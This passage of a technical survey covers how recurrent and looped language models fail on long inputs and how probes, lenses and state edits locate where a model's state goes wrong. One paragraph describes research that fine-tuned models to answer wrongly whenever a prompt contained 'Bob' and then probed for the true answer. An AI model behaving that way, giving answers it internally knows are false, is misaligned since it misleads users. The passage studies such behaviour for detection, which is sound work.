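In ordinary text, the first few tokens should rarely matter thousands of tokens later. But removing them considerably changed the prediction of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 checkpoint at position 8,192. A large change on one document is not necessarily an error, because the first page of a contract may define a word used on the last. The researchers therefore averaged the change over a dataset.

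Effective Remembrance and perplexity by position both use only the model's outputs. A customer who receives next-token probabilities from a hosted model could calculate them and find this failure without seeing the state, if they test long inputs. An operator who knows the training length could also count the tokens since the last reset to see when the input exceeds it. Reading the state also shows which layers and heads have drifted.

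### Testing the diagnosis by changing the starting state

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, briefly training the model on them should fix it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training official Mamba-2 checkpoints for 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training. The models normally start each sequence from a state of zeros, and the researchers compared four other starting states.

| Starting state | Result after 100 steps |
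|---|---|
| Random noise with the same variance everywhere | Slight improvement at 370M, still fails at 780M and 1.3B |
| Noise fitted to the mean and variance of each head's final states | Clear improvement at 370M and 780M, still fails at 1.3B |
| Final state of a different sequence ("state passing") | Works to 32k tokens at every size tested |
| Final state of the previous chunk of the same long text | Works to 32k tokens at every size tested |

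With 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2k tokens could handle 128k. State passing is the most informative of the four tests. It starts a text from the leftovers of an unrelated one, so the model gets no long documents to learn from, only realistic states. (One sequence in ten still starts from zeros, so that the model can also handle a fresh start.)

The fitted noise matched each head's mean and variance, but its entries were drawn independently, and it failed on the largest model. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect that the entries of a larger model's state depend more strongly on one another. If so, a novelty score based only on each head's mean and variance would miss part of what makes a state realistic.

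A model could pass the perplexity test by ignoring everything but the latest 2,048 tokens. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models with fitted noise to find a five-digit number hidden in filler text, again on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The 780M model then found the number every time in texts of 256k tokens.

### Why a large norm is not a failure signal

The state-passing result is a strong argument against using the growing spread as an alarm, for example by warning whenever the norm (the overall size) of the state exceeds its largest value in training. After state passing, the model's state had a larger norm than the original's at almost every position, and the model still worked on long sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the problem comes from a distribution that keeps changing after the training length, not from large values. A threshold set on the original 130M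 checkpoint and applied to the repaired one could trigger alarms throughout a text that the model was handling well.

The comparison is between two sets of weights, so growth within one shipped model might still be informative about that model. In the official 130M checkpoint, the state grows at positions beyond the model's training length. But anything that increases with length, including the token count, would show the same pattern. A more convincing test would compare texts of equal length to see whether the model predicts worse on those that produce larger states.

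The experiment also does not show why state passing works. The further training exposed the model to states from late in a sequence, but it also changed the updates so that the spread stayed nearly constant past position 2,048. Either effect might explain the improvement.

### States that fail to forget

A year earlier, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, had blamed the same failure on poor forgetting. In Mamba-2, each head follows

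$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old state that the head keeps and $\bar B_t x_t$ is what it adds. The share of the first token left at step $t$ is the product $\alpha_2\alpha_3\cdots\alpha_t$. In layer 38 of the 370M model, three of the first eight heads still kept over 99.7% of it after 8k tokens. That works out at an average $\alpha$ of about 0.9999996, so a random walk with this forgetting factor would take millions of steps to level off.

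A state that keeps every token suffers from interference. To recall token $s$, a head multiplies its state by a query vector that matches $\bar B_s$. This returns the content of token $s$ plus a little of every other token whose vector overlaps with the query. The vectors have 128 dimensions in Mamba-2, so at most 128 of them can have no overlap with each other, and the errors add up as more tokens arrive. Chen and colleagues tested recall by hiding a five-digit number in filler text. Except for the 130M model, the Mamba-2 checkpoints were nearly perfect up to 8k tokens, but past 16k they did poorly or failed completely, even when the number was close to the end. This suggests interference, as expected, because models that had only forgotten old tokens would still have recalled recent ones.

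The researchers then inspected the 370M model head by head on a text made entirely of line breaks. The mean and variance of some heads changed sharply once the text exceeded the training length. In one of those heads at 20k tokens, a few outlying entries caused most of the increase, while the others stayed fairly stable. They report similar behaviour on ordinary text. Logging these statistics takes little storage, since the model's state contains 12.9 million numbers, but a mean and a variance for each of its 1,536 heads total only 3,072.

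Chen and colleagues tested their explanation without retraining, by changing the update while the model ran. One remedy multiplied every $\alpha_t$ by 0.9999 and every $\bar B_t$ by 0.75. The change to $\alpha_t$ alone leaves a token with at most 44% of its original strength after 8,192 steps. The other remedy subtracted old content directly. Subtracting what remains of $h_{t-r}$ from $h_t$ gives a head's state from the last $r$ tokens alone, and this requires storing only the two states and the product of the intervening $\alpha$ values. Both remedies reduced the loss on long texts, though the first worsened performance on short texts.

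They attribute the poor forgetting to a state that is too large for the training sequences. If everything in a sequence fits in the state, training does not reward discarding any of it. They trained models of several sizes on different lengths and found that the shortest length that taught a model to forget rose linearly with the size of its state. Their formula gives about 62,000 tokens for the 370M model. The fit is almost perfect, but it is based on a handful of models.

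The two papers disagree about the length of the sequences used to train the official checkpoints. Chen and colleagues say 8k tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu say 2,048. The lower figure is more credible because Gu co-designed Mamba. If the higher figure were right, the doubled spread at position 8,192 would lie at the edge of the training range rather than far outside it.

### Comparing the explanations

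Both accounts describe overfitting to short sequences and predict that longer training sequences help, while more training on short ones hurts. But Chen and colleagues attribute the harm to the state holding too much old material, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute it to the rest of the network not having learned to use the state, regardless of what produced that state.

State passing does not settle whether the failure comes from poor forgetting or from unfamiliar states. The model worked with larger norms, which suggests that a large state is not harmful in itself. However, state passing also reduced the influence of distant tokens. It may have taught the model to forget, because training that starts from the state left by an unrelated text rewards discarding that state. The fitted noise result slightly favours unfamiliarity as the cause, because a model could have learned to discard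 noise too, yet the 1.3B model did not recover, though that test lasted only 100 steps. Most likely, poor forgetting is one way for a state to leave the range it had in training.

Reducing forgetting can sometimes improve retrieval. *SpectralShift* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adjusted forgetting in Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that erases what it has stored under a key before writing something new there. The change let more directions of the state survive from a hidden fact to the question about it, while keeping the fast-fading directions. Average retrieval scores rose from 8.60 to 32.93 at 8k tokens and from 10.07 to 30.47 at 32k. An alarm triggered by slow forgetting would have been more likely to flag the improved model than the original.

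Jiang (2026), in *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, looks for the cause in the training signal that must travel back from a late error to the earlier state that caused it. Rescaling that signal during training, without changing the model's forward computation, lowered prediction loss in all 14 tests at lengths up to 128k tokens. This could explain why models trained on short sequences fail to learn good long-run updates, and it is compatible with both accounts.

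Transformers, which have no compressed state to drift, can also fail on text longer than they were trained on. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* that transformers' performance on such text got worse as training continued. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, helped both transformers and Mamba-2. An investigator who sees a recurrent model fail on long inputs therefore has to check whether its state is the cause.

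### Current models

Results from 2026 no longer show a general collapse. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) compares 1.3B recurrent models trained on 4k tokens, all of which predicted text better at 32k than at 4k. In *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026), a 3B Mamba model trained on 1,024 tokens had a steady average score on realistic tasks from 2k to 16k. But its score for finding a hidden fact fell from 76% to 22% over that range, so a steady average can conceal a serious loss. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) still found that Mamba got worse once an image had about four times as many pieces as in training.

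Many newly released models are hybrids, which alternate recurrent layers with attention layers that can look up individual tokens. Their developers also train them on far longer sequences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the final training phase of NVIDIA's model of that name used 121 billion tokens, in a mix of 512k-token and 4k-token sequences. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the model's average loss kept falling with length over the whole tested range. The average is taken from the start of the text, so a modest rise in loss near the end could be hard to see.

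Training on longer sequences may have raised the length at which drift begins without eliminating it. *Priming* (2026) extends 8B hybrids beyond their native 128k tokens by processing the text in separate chunks and merging the recurrent states. According to the paper, the merging corrects unfamiliar state dynamics, but the best results also required adjusting the attention layers. *Mamba-3* (2026) removes a normalisation layer from its purely recurrent models but finds that hybrids need it to handle long texts. Nobody seems to have published head-by-head state measurements for the large released hybrids, whose attention layers could keep the answers correct while a recurrent state drifts.

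Some released models fail on long inputs for another reason, which an alarm on the state's norm is not designed to detect. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested two Mamba-2 models, an 8B model from NVIDIA and the 7.3B Codestral-Mamba, by giving them a name to look up and then a long phone book. Because the name came first, the models only had to remember one entry, but they still did badly on long lists. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phone books. Probes on the state, using professions instead of phone numbers, showed that the model stored the entry more clearly and in earlier layers when the word was there. The gates that control writing to the state depend on the current token, and without the marker, the signal that an entry mattered often reached them only after the layers that needed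 to store it. Copying the gate values for ten tokens from the marked run to the unmarked one almost closed the gap.

Finally, the rounding errors that a low-precision state carries from step to step can add drift of their own. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) writes the update of the stored state with an error $e_t$:

$$h_{q,t} = A_t h_{q,t-1} + B_t x_t + e_t$$

Without forgetting, independent errors of typical size $\epsilon$ and mean zero would add up to about $90\epsilon$ after 8,192 steps, as in the random walk, while errors that all pushed the same way would reach $8{,}192\epsilon$. Ordinary rounding always moves a given value in the same direction, so its errors can build up in that direction. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that storing the state in 8 bits with stochastic rounding largely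 preserved the accuracy of the 32-bit state.

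## Finding the step at which the state goes wrong

A novelty score or a growing norm can show that a state is unusual, but not what is wrong with it or when it went wrong. A probe can help with both questions if the investigator knows what information the task required, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural when a language model is choosing a verb. The investigator can fit probes to the states at successive steps and look for the step at which the results for runs that ended badly begin to differ from those for runs that ended well.

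### Fitting the probes

The investigator runs the frozen model on labelled sequences and saves its state at every step. The label describes what the state ought to hold, so it need not mention failure at all. (Probes that forecast failure directly use the same method with different labels.) If $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of entry $j$ over the training sequences, the standardised state and the probe are

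$$z_{t,j} = \frac{h_{t,j} - m_j}{s_j}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(w^\top z_t + b)$$

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[y_n \ln p_n + (1-y_n)\ln(1-p_n)\big] + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $y_n$ is the label, 0 or 1, and the last term penalises large weights. This penalty is the reason for standardising. An entry of an LSTM's memory cell that ranges between −10 and 10 needs only a tenth of the weight of an entry that ranges between −1 and 1 to have the same effect, so on raw states the penalty would favour the larger entry even if it held less information.

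Each sequence has to go entirely into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a probe fitted on steps 100 and 102 of a recording can score well on step 101 just by recognising the recording. Altered copies of the same sentence also have to stay together, for the same reason.

To locate a fault, the investigator fits a separate probe for each *read site*, a combination of layer, component and time step. An LSTM with two layers and five components per layer has 70 read sites over seven steps, so some probes will score well by luck. On 100 test sentences with two equally common labels, a probe performing at chance averages 50% accuracy, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best of 70 independent probes performing at chance would average about 62%. Choosing the best read site on one set of sequences and measuring its accuracy on another avoids this problem.

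### Grammatical number in an LSTM

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied this method to a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, which Gulordava and colleagues had already trained and released. They studied how the model makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the letter from the lawyers arrives". The model has to retain the information that "letter" is singular while it processes the plural "lawyers". They call a noun an *attractor* if it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, as "lawyers" does here. They count the model as correct if it gives the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.

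They ran 1,000 sentences through the model, each with five words between subject and verb. At every word they saved the hidden activation, the memory cell and the three gates of both layers, which makes ten components. They labelled each saved vector by whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural, and fitted one probe, which they call a *diagnostic classifier*, to each component. They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the model chose the right verb form and sentences where it chose the wrong one. The accuracies below are averages over all steps and several kinds of sentence.

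| Component | First layer, model right / wrong | Second layer, model right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.91 / 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.86 / 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 / 0.56 | 0.87 / 0.60 |

The correct verb was much harder to predict from the model's state when the model was about to choose the wrong one. Predictions were most accurate when made from the second layer's hidden activation and memory cell. Plotted word by word, accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb. In sentences with an attractor noun, the accuracy curves for correct and incorrect verb choices separated at that noun, a split that did not appear in sentences without an attractor.

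### Training at one step and testing at another

A probe's accuracy can drop because the model has moved the information rather than lost it. Suppose a state has two entries, and the first stores whether the subject is singular or plural at step 0. At step 1, the model copies this value to the second entry and clears the first. A probe fitted at step 0 is then no better than chance at step 1, even though a probe fitted at step 1 is perfect.

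Giulianelli and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe at each step and tested it at every step. This gives a table that neuroscientists call a *temporal generalisation matrix*:

$$A_{ij} = \text{accuracy at step } j \text{ of the probe fitted at step } i$$

The diagonal, where $i = j$, shows how well a linear probe can read the information at each step. The other entries show whether the model keeps that information in the same form across steps. All the test sentences had the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. The researchers probed the memory cell of the second layer.

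On sentences the model got right, probes were accurate at the steps they were fitted on, with only a slight dip at the attractor. Probes fitted at steps 1 to 5 also worked at each other's steps, but they were less accurate on the model's states at the subject and the verb. The researchers concluded that the model stores the number in a short-lived form around the subject and then in a stable form until the verb. The probe from step 4 worked best across the sentence.

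On sentences the model got wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at steps 0 and 1, before the attractor had appeared. A monitor that checked only the choice of verb would have found the error about six words later. The probe's accuracy is an average over a group of sentences, so it does not show that every error began at the subject. Some nouns may also be hard to classify as singular or plural, which would make both the probe and the model less accurate without one causing the other.

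The attractor did much more damage at steps 4 and 5, where the probes' accuracy on these sentences fell below chance. This suggests that the attractor's number had overwritten the subject's, at least in the entries on which the probes relied most. Giulianelli and colleagues took the low accuracy to mean that the state no longer contained any information about the subject's number, but in that case the probes should have scored about 50%.

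### Changing the state after the subject

To test whether the early difference mattered, the researchers stopped the model just after the subject and adjusted its state. They applied probes to the hidden activation and memory cell of both layers, compared each prediction with the correct number, and moved the activations a little in the direction that reduced the error. For a logistic probe on unstandardised activations, the rule is

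$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

with $\eta = 0.5$. If the correct label is 1 and the probe gives 0.9, the state moves by $0.05w$. If the probe gives 0.2, it moves by $0.4w$. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

The test set contained 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by replacing words with random words of the same grammatical type. The error counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

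| Sentences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 natural | 78.1% | 85.4% | 9 | 6 |
| 369 nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% | 108 | 90 |

The gain on natural sentences comes from a net change of three sentences. The nonsense set gives more evidence, but its sentences come in groups of nine with the same structure, so they are not independent.

The adjustment seems to have been specific, since the model's predictions of other words hardly changed. It also made the subject's number easier to read at later steps, including from the gates, which the researchers had not adjusted. In a sentence beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests" before the adjustment. Afterwards it preferred "suggests" by about two to one, if the published scores are natural logarithms. That sentence has no plural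 noun to act as an attractor, so something else must have caused the error.

The adjustment requires the correct answer, so it can test an explanation of a failure but cannot repair a live product. Giulianelli and colleagues report no comparison with an equally large change to the state in an unrelated direction. Such a comparison would show how much of the gain came from restoring the grammatical number and how much from disturbing the state.

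### Containing, using and causing

The study contains evidence for three different claims, which are easy to confuse when diagnosing a failure.

A probe that beats chance on new sequences is enough to show that the state contains the information. The output may still not depend on it. For example, the head that computes $\sigma(4h_1)$ does not use $h_2$.

Evidence that the model uses the information comes from changing that information in the state and seeing the output change as expected. Moving the state towards "singular" or "plural" after the subject changed the model's preferred verb accordingly.

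To support the claim that losing the information caused the error, the investigator has to restore the information in failed runs and see whether they now succeed. Restoring it at the subject of the sentence removed a third of the errors on natural sentences and a sixth of those on nonsense sentences, after subtracting any new errors. Losing the information there therefore seems to explain some failures, but most remained after a change of this size. A larger change might have fixed more.

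Copying the entire state from a successful run would be a poor test of the last claim. A deterministic recurrent model's outputs depend only on its current state and remaining inputs, so if those inputs are the same, the outputs will match the successful run's whatever was wrong with the old state. The test is informative only if it restores one piece of information and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

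### Control tasks

A large enough probe can learn a task by itself from almost any state that identifies the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it as a control task. Language models don't learn these labels in training, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

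They tested this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read text in both directions. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe was only 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at memorising, which is a good reason to start with a linear one. The choice of measure could also affect which layer someone identifies as storing a piece of information. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

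*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that control tasks are unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how compactly it lets one encode the labels. This score reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it, and avoids the tuning that selective probes need.

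When a failure develops over time, position in the sequence may be the most important thing to control for. Suppose a model fails at 10% of steps in the first half of each recording and 30% in the second. A probe that detects only which half a state comes from has an AUROC of 0.66 for failure, but it cannot distinguish good states from bad ones within the same half. States that grow with sequence length, as in Mamba-2, would make it easy for a probe to rely on position in this way.

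*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to check whether its probes on transformers rely only on a state's position. The probes predict whether copying a hidden state from the model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. This happens more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could beat chance using position alone. The first control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by working out the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves how often each position succeeds. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, so they had found something besides position. The same shuffle would work on the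 logs of a recurrent model.

### Removing units

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the same LSTM as Giulianelli and colleagues, but asked which units it needs to choose the right verb form. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the model still chose correctly. Zeroing two units in the second layer lowered accuracy most, number 776 for plural subjects and number 988 for singular ones.

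| Sentences | Full model | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, singular noun before the verb | 92.0% | 48.0% | fell by less than 10% |
| Singular subject, plural noun before the verb | 87.2% | fell by less than 10% | 54.2% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9% | 75.3% | fell by less than 10% |

The input gates of these *long-range* LSTM units open at the subject, and the units store its grammatical number. The input gates then stay nearly closed and the forget gates stay near 1, so later nouns cannot replace what is stored. A third unit, unit 1150, is active from the subject to the verb. Its connections push the forget gates of both long-range units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0.

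Removing either long-range unit did not affect performance on simple sentences, because the model also stores grammatical number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues found ten short-range units that hold the number of the latest noun. Removing all ten harmed performance on simple sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did. A test that removed one unit at a time would have missed them, so when removing a unit has no effect, the reason may just be that other units store the same information.

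The short-range units probably also explain why the earlier probes scored below chance. The researchers fitted a linear probe at the subject, using all the units except 776 and 988. Around the second noun, its AUROC fell to zero, where chance is 0.5, so the probe was reading the wrong noun's number almost perfectly. But the long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the model chose the wrong verb.

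That last finding has no published counts, but it changes the diagnosis. The 2018 probes suggested that the state had lost the subject's number, but it now seems that one or two entries often still held it and the short-range units outweighed them at the output. The fault may therefore lie in how the model combines the information it stores, much as some robot policies act wrongly even though their state contains the right answer.

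Removing a striking change in the state can also show that the change is harmless. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trained small looped transformers in which the state's norm reached about 39,000 to 56,000, compared with 44 to 77 in models trained with a different output head. The output head in the large-norm models rescales the state before reading it, so the norm does not show in the output. Resetting the norm after each loop to its value after the first loop roughly halved the final norm and changed the loss by at most 0.0005. However, the large norm meant that later loops could barely change the state's direction, so they added almost nothing to the prediction.

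### Mamba and RWKV

Newer recurrent language models are much larger than the 2018 LSTM, and their layers resemble those of transformers. Each layer adds its result to a running vector for the current token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer also has a recurrent state, which is separate from the residual stream.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tried several tools made for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent language model. One was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output head to the residual stream partway through the network, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The *tuned lens* first applies a linear correction fitted for each layer:

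$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. The tuned lens could help find the layer at which a prediction goes wrong, but it would be less useful for finding the earlier token at which the memory went wrong, because it doesn't read the recurrent state.

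Only one of their experiments changed that state directly. The researchers averaged the states from prompts that asked for one behaviour, subtracted the average for the opposite behaviour, and added the difference to the state of a new run. Adding it once, at the end of an English prompt, made a 7B RWKV model write its story in French. A vector normally has to be added to the residual stream at every token, but the recurrent state carries the change forward. This is good evidence that the model uses what is in its state, though a vector this broad cannot show which part of the state matters.

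They also fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt contained the name Bob, and fitted probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice instead. On hard questions with Bob, logistic probes identified the true answer with an average AUROC of 0.76 in a 2.8B Mamba model and 0.69 in a transformer of similar size. Scores varied widely by task. The extended version, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), reports 0.97 for Mamba on a sentiment task but only 0.46 and 0.50 on two arithmetic tasks. These probes also read the residual stream, so they do not locate errors in the recurrent memory.

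### Huginn

Huginn is a 3.5B-parameter looped transformer. It runs two blocks once, then loops through four blocks repeatedly, then runs two final blocks, called the *coda*. The "step" at which its state goes wrong is therefore one pass through the loop rather than a position in the text.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn's state while it solved problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn worked step by step, the 6 should become readable before the 7. They decoded the state with the logit lens and with a *coda lens*, which runs the state through the coda first. On 67 problems that Huginn got right, the two numbers became readable at about the same time. In most cases the two numbers swapped ranks around the sixth pass, which the paper does not explain. Lu and colleagues caution that step-by-step reasoning may exist in a form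 their tools cannot detect.

The two lenses also gave different results for the same states. After the fourth block, the logit lens returned unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits. After the first block, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned general words such as "answer". An investigator using only one lens could have concluded that the model lost the calculation at one block and recovered it at the next.

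Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a lens based on how a small change in the state at one point affects the state at a later point, averaged over 1,000 text samples:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

Multiplying a state by this matrix estimates its contribution to the later state, which the output head then turns into words. On Huginn, a lens worked only for states from the last one or two passes before its target, so the researchers fitted several. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third pass to the last of the sixteen. Information seemed to build up from pass to pass when they used only a few lenses, but the trend disappeared when they fitted one for every pass.

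Removal tests supported the readings. Deleting the answer's direction from Huginn's state made every previously correct answer wrong, while deleting an unrelated word's direction changed none of them. But in Ouro, another looped model, deleting one concept's direction during the second loop left all 42 answers correct, because later loops rebuilt that direction. Deleting ten directions left only 6 correct.

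Huginn receives the encoded input again at every pass and depends on it to keep the answer it has found. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying the input halfway through, the answer's median rank worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then fell to chance. When they instead switched to the input of a different question, the model reached the new question's answer in all 30 tests, even with only the last few passes left. A wrong state at an early pass may therefore have no lasting effect, unlike in an LSTM, which receives the subject only once.

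*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) gives some support to Lu and colleagues' result in a smaller model. Lam-Muir trained a 30M looped model on invented facts and asked it questions that required chaining up to ten of them. The median number of passes rose from one to four as the chains got longer, but the intermediate facts never became readable through the output head. This is a single-author preprint about one small model, but it shows that a model can combine several facts correctly without passing through states that a vocabulary lens can read.

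Wang and Reid also come close to diagnosing a failure. They asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the lira, and "Italy" grew stronger in its state from loop to loop. Huginn answered the euro, and words for Italy or its currency hardly appeared in its state at any pass. This suggests that Huginn never identified the country but doesn't prove it, because the lens detects only information that is influencing the next token. Huginn may have identified Italy and failed to use that information.

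## When the state is right and the output is wrong

A model can have the right information in its activations and still give the wrong output. When the LSTM chose the wrong verb form, one or two of its units usually still held the subject's number, and Huginn may have identified Italy without using that information. Fixing such a failure requires changing how the later parts of the model use the information. A better camera or encoder would not help, because the information is already in the activations.

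The main cases involve transformers and concern the activations at a single step, rather than a compressed memory that the model carries from one step to the next.

### Perceptual and cognitive failure

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) names the two kinds of failure. In a *perceptual failure*, a linear probe cannot find the necessary visual information in the model's last layer. In a *cognitive failure*, the probe finds it but the model still answers wrongly.

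The study covers five vision-language models, one of them in two versions. Each has a vision encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. All have fewer than four billion parameters, because the computers in cars can't run much larger models.

The researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator, to make sets of images that differ in only one respect. Two images might show the same road in the same weather, with and without a pedestrian. Other sets varied the number of pedestrians or traffic barrels, which of a truck's blinkers was on, which side of the road a pedestrian was walking on, or which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing. Because the scenery is the same throughout a set, a probe can't use it to tell the images apart. The objects were 5 to 50 metres from the camera, and the test images came from a simulated town that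 the probes had not seen.

For each image, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Which of the truck's blinkers is on?" They compared its answer with the prediction of a linear probe fitted to the last layer's activations at the final token. The model's output head applies a linear map to that same vector, so they consider a linear probe a fair test there.

InternVL3.5 showed the clearest cognitive failure on blinkers at 5 metres, where the probe was almost perfect but the model's answers were close to chance. At 20 metres or more, the failure was perceptual, since all the models' encoders seemed to keep too little detail to tell the blinkers apart. Wrong answers to the same question may therefore need different fixes depending on how far away the truck is.

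Some failures fit neither category well. In the model Ovis2.5, the encoder kept enough spatial detail to show which way a nearby object was facing, but probes found little of that detail in the language model. The definition makes this a perceptual failure because the information is missing from the last layer, but improving the encoder would probably not help.

A cognitive failure can also have a simpler cause than its name suggests. Suppose a model answers "left" to every question about blinkers. It will be right half the time, even if its score for "left" is always higher when the left blinker is on. A customer who receives the scores could then correct every answer by subtracting a constant from the score for "left", without reading any activations.

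Theodoridis and colleagues also added the probes' directions to the activations while the models described images. This could make a model describe a right blinker instead of a left one, or leave a person out of its description, so the models can use these directions, but it did not work for orientation. They suggest a better encoder for perceptual failures and better training of the link between vision and language for cognitive ones, but tested neither. Their probes for the presence and number of pedestrians also worked fairly well on real photographs, but the results on blinkers and orientation come only from the simulator.

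### Where a robot arm reaches

*Vision-language-action models* are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They often reach for the place where an object stood in training, even after someone has moved it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports this in simulation for two such models, OpenVLA and π0.

In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy that reaches for the wrong place has lost track of the object. They ran OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, on 300 simulated episodes from the LIBERO-plus benchmark in which the objects' layout had changed. They used a probe to estimate the object's position from the policy's activations. They then measured how far the object's true position was from this estimate and from the gripper when it first closed.

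| Episodes | Probe's error | Gripper's error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9 cm | 23.6 cm |
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

The text of *ProbeAct* disagrees with its table. The text gives the probe's error on failed episodes as 12.4 cm, where the table has 10.4 cm, and puts both the probe's and the gripper's errors on successful episodes between 5 and 8 cm. The table's averages fit 10.4 cm somewhat better. If every episode counts equally, the success rate calculated from the probe's column is 50% with 10.4 cm and 61% with 12.4 cm, and the rate calculated from the gripper's column is 42%. With either figure, the probe's error on failed episodes is about a third of the gripper's.

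In failed episodes, the probe's error was much smaller than the arm's but still three times the probe's error on successes, so perception may have contributed to some of the failures. Fan Zhang and colleagues place the fault exclusively in the action head, the part that turns activations into movements, but their probe reads layer 8, many layers before the action head. Probes on layer 28 were nearly as accurate on ordinary validation data ($R^2$ of 0.934 against 0.968), which makes a late fault plausible, but the team did not report this comparison for failed episodes.

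### How ProbeAct corrects the arm

ProbeAct detects a failed grasp in two ways. The gripper may close completely, which means that nothing is between its fingers, or it may rise while the probe's estimate of the object's height stays the same. After the first failure, ProbeAct pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. After a second failure in the same area, it puts a virtual barrier of radius $r$ around the failure point $c$. If $x$ is the gripper's position and $u$ the movement the policy requests, the barrier function and the corrected movement are

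$$b(x) = \|x - c\|^2 - r^2, \qquad u' = u + \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{-\gamma\, b(x) - \nabla b(x)^\top u}{\|\nabla b(x)\|^2}\right)\nabla b(x)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the arm may approach the barrier. For example, let the gripper be 6 cm from the failure point, with $r = 5$ cm and $\gamma = 1$. If the policy requests a movement of 2 cm straight towards that point, the filter reduces it to 0.92 cm. It does not change sideways movement.

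With these corrections, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-plus rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. The gain was largest when the robot started from an unusual position (31.9% to 40.3%) and almost zero when only the background changed (93.3% to 93.5%). All these tests were in simulation.

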